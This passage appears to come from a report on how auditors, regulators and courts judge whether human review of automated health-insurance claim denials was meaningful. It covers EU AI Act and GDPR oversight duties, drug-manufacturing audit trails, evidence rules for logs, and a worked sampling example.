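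The legal minimum for keeping records is six months, which is short for a disputed decision. Under that minimum alone, an insurer could delete the entry for case 20618 in mid-November 2026. Nick van Terheyden, the physician whose vitamin D test Cigna refused to pay for, waited seven months for an independent reviewer to decide in his favour. The patients who sued Cigna in 2023 have a trial date in November 2027. Other laws may require insurers to keep records for longer, but an insurer that kept them for only six months could delete the evidence before a patient knew to ask for it.

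None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses | 2 December 2027 |
| AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

The European Union's amending regulation does not change the wording of Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26, but for AI in some regulated products it allows limits on many of the Act's requirements where product law already gives equal or better protection. The requirements that can be limited include automatic logging, the supplier's duty to keep logs, and human oversight, but not the duties that Article 26 places on the organisation using the system. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements the limits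 apply to.

The amendment also changed a general duty to train staff about AI. Companies must take measures to support their staff's understanding but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. This shouldn't excuse an insurer that assigns oversight to someone who doesn't understand the system, because Article 26 separately requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority.

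It is still unclear what an inspector will want to see under Article 14 of the EU AI Act. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, complains that nobody says how to meet the article's human oversight requirement or how to enforce it. She is right for now about how to meet it, and one purpose of the delay is to give Europe's standards bodies time to explain how companies can comply. Her complaint about enforcement is too strong, because national authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, though some countries may still be setting those authorities up.

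A practitioner contributing to *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* expects companies to use AI agents to check whether each decision met the legal conditions for oversight. Another replies that such agents can verify that a step took place, but can't supply the reasons for a decision if nobody recorded them. The second contributor has the better argument. An agent could confirm that Dr Moreno had the power to overturn the denial and almost six hours to use it, but not whether she considered doing so.

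These duties might not apply to the hypothetical insurer even if it operated in Europe, because the Act's original list of high-risk uses expressly includes risk assessment and pricing for health insurance, but not decisions about claims.

### Token involvement under data-protection law

European data-protection law addresses the substance of a review more directly. The General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on people. A company can't avoid the restriction by adding a person who has no effect on the decision. In guidance adopted in 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities said that human oversight must be meaningful and not a token gesture, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

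Under this approach, the quality of the review helps determine which rules apply to the decision. Suppose a European insurer's doctor approves 50 denials with one click and has never looked at the patients' records. The log would show a person's name beside every denial, but it would also show 50 denials in one second. That record would be some of the best evidence against the insurer, which would have difficulty arguing that a person had meaningfully taken part in the decisions.

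### Audit trails in drug manufacturing

Drug regulators have required automatic trails for much longer than AI regulators have. In the United States, Part 11 of the FDA's regulations requires secure, computer-generated, time-stamped audit trails that record whenever someone creates, changes or deletes an electronic record. In Europe, the 2011 version of Annex 11 to the rules on good manufacturing practice also requires companies to review these trails regularly. Without review, deletions can go unnoticed even when the trail records them, as happened with 25 deleted tests at the laboratory that left its trail unread.

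Part 11 also sensibly requires a signed electronic record to show the signer's name, the date and time, and what the signature means, such as review, approval or authorship. A similar rule might have prevented the confusion among nurses and nuclear operators about what their signatures confirmed. The insurer could replace its Confirm button with one that says "I have read the medical file and agree with this denial". A clinician could still press it without reading the file, but could not later claim to have misunderstood what it meant.

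Reviewing an audit trail works well for finding tests that somebody deleted or repeated, but poorly for checking whether an analyst interpreted a genuine result correctly, which is mostly what the insurer needs to know.

### Getting a log into court

A party that wants to use a computer's records in a US federal court has to show that they are what the party says they are. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can do this with evidence that describes the system and shows that it produces an accurate result. Since December 2017, Rule 902 has let a qualified person provide that evidence in a signed certificate instead of testifying in person to authenticate the records.

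Getting a record admitted as evidence is much easier than proving a case with it. Suppose a patient sues over the denial of case 20618. The insurer's head of IT could certify that the review software accurately records the account, the time and the button pressed. The patient's lawyer could still object to the entry on other grounds, or argue that the log is incomplete and that 94 seconds was too short. A judge or jury would then decide how much the entry proves. The certificate can't establish whether Dr Moreno read the file, because the head of IT doesn't know.

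Criminal courts in England and Wales initially require less evidence that a log is reliable, because they still presume that computers work properly, as they did with the Post Office's Horizon system. That presumption covers only the computer, so a court that accepted every timestamp in the insurer's log would still need other evidence to decide whether the review was any good.

### What each would make of the insurer's evidence

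The institutions ask different questions, so a record that satisfies one may be of little use to another:

| Rules | A log alone | A signature alone | What would support a claim of substance |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCAOB standards and staff guidance | The auditor must test it, or the controls over it, before using it | Little or no evidence that a review worked | Examining how reviewers reached selected decisions, and repeating them |
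| COSO's guidance | Useful for tracing a decision | One suggested measure among several | Sampling, repeating the work and evaluating the reviewers |
| EU AI Act | Can meet the logging duty, but not the oversight duty | Doesn't show that the person could intervene | People able to understand and override the system |
| EU data-protection guidance | Doesn't make a token review meaningful | Doesn't make a token review meaningful | A reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision |
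| Drug-manufacturing rules | Someone must review it regularly under the European rules | Must state its meaning under the US rules | Evidence beyond the trail and the signature |
| US federal evidence rules | Needs proof or a certificate that the system is accurate | A certificate can authenticate the log | Whatever else persuades the judge or jury |

Most auditors, regulators and courts would give little weight to the claims director's statement that clinicians reviewed every denial and that "this control operated effectively". An auditor would ask about the twelve letters, the query behind "every" and the basis for "effectively". A data-protection authority would want to know whether clinicians ever changed a result. A patient's lawyer would probably welcome the statement, because such a confident claim is easier to challenge.

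Suppose the director instead asked internal audit to draw 200 of the quarter's denials at random and have clinicians from outside her department decide them again, without seeing the first decision. The second clinicians disagree with 31. She could then write:

"The review software recorded a clinician's decision for 6,000 of the 6,012 denial letters sent in the quarter. Internal audit is investigating the other 12. Independent clinicians decided 200 of the recorded cases again and reached a different decision in 31."

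An auditor could check the first sentence against the log and the contractor's count, and the third by looking at the 200 cases. The director's signature would make her responsible for both. But if careful clinicians normally disagree about 10% of denials, chance alone would produce 31 or more disagreements in only about one in a hundred such samples. Her good evidence about the reviews would then be a reason not to sign a statement that the reviews had operated effectively.
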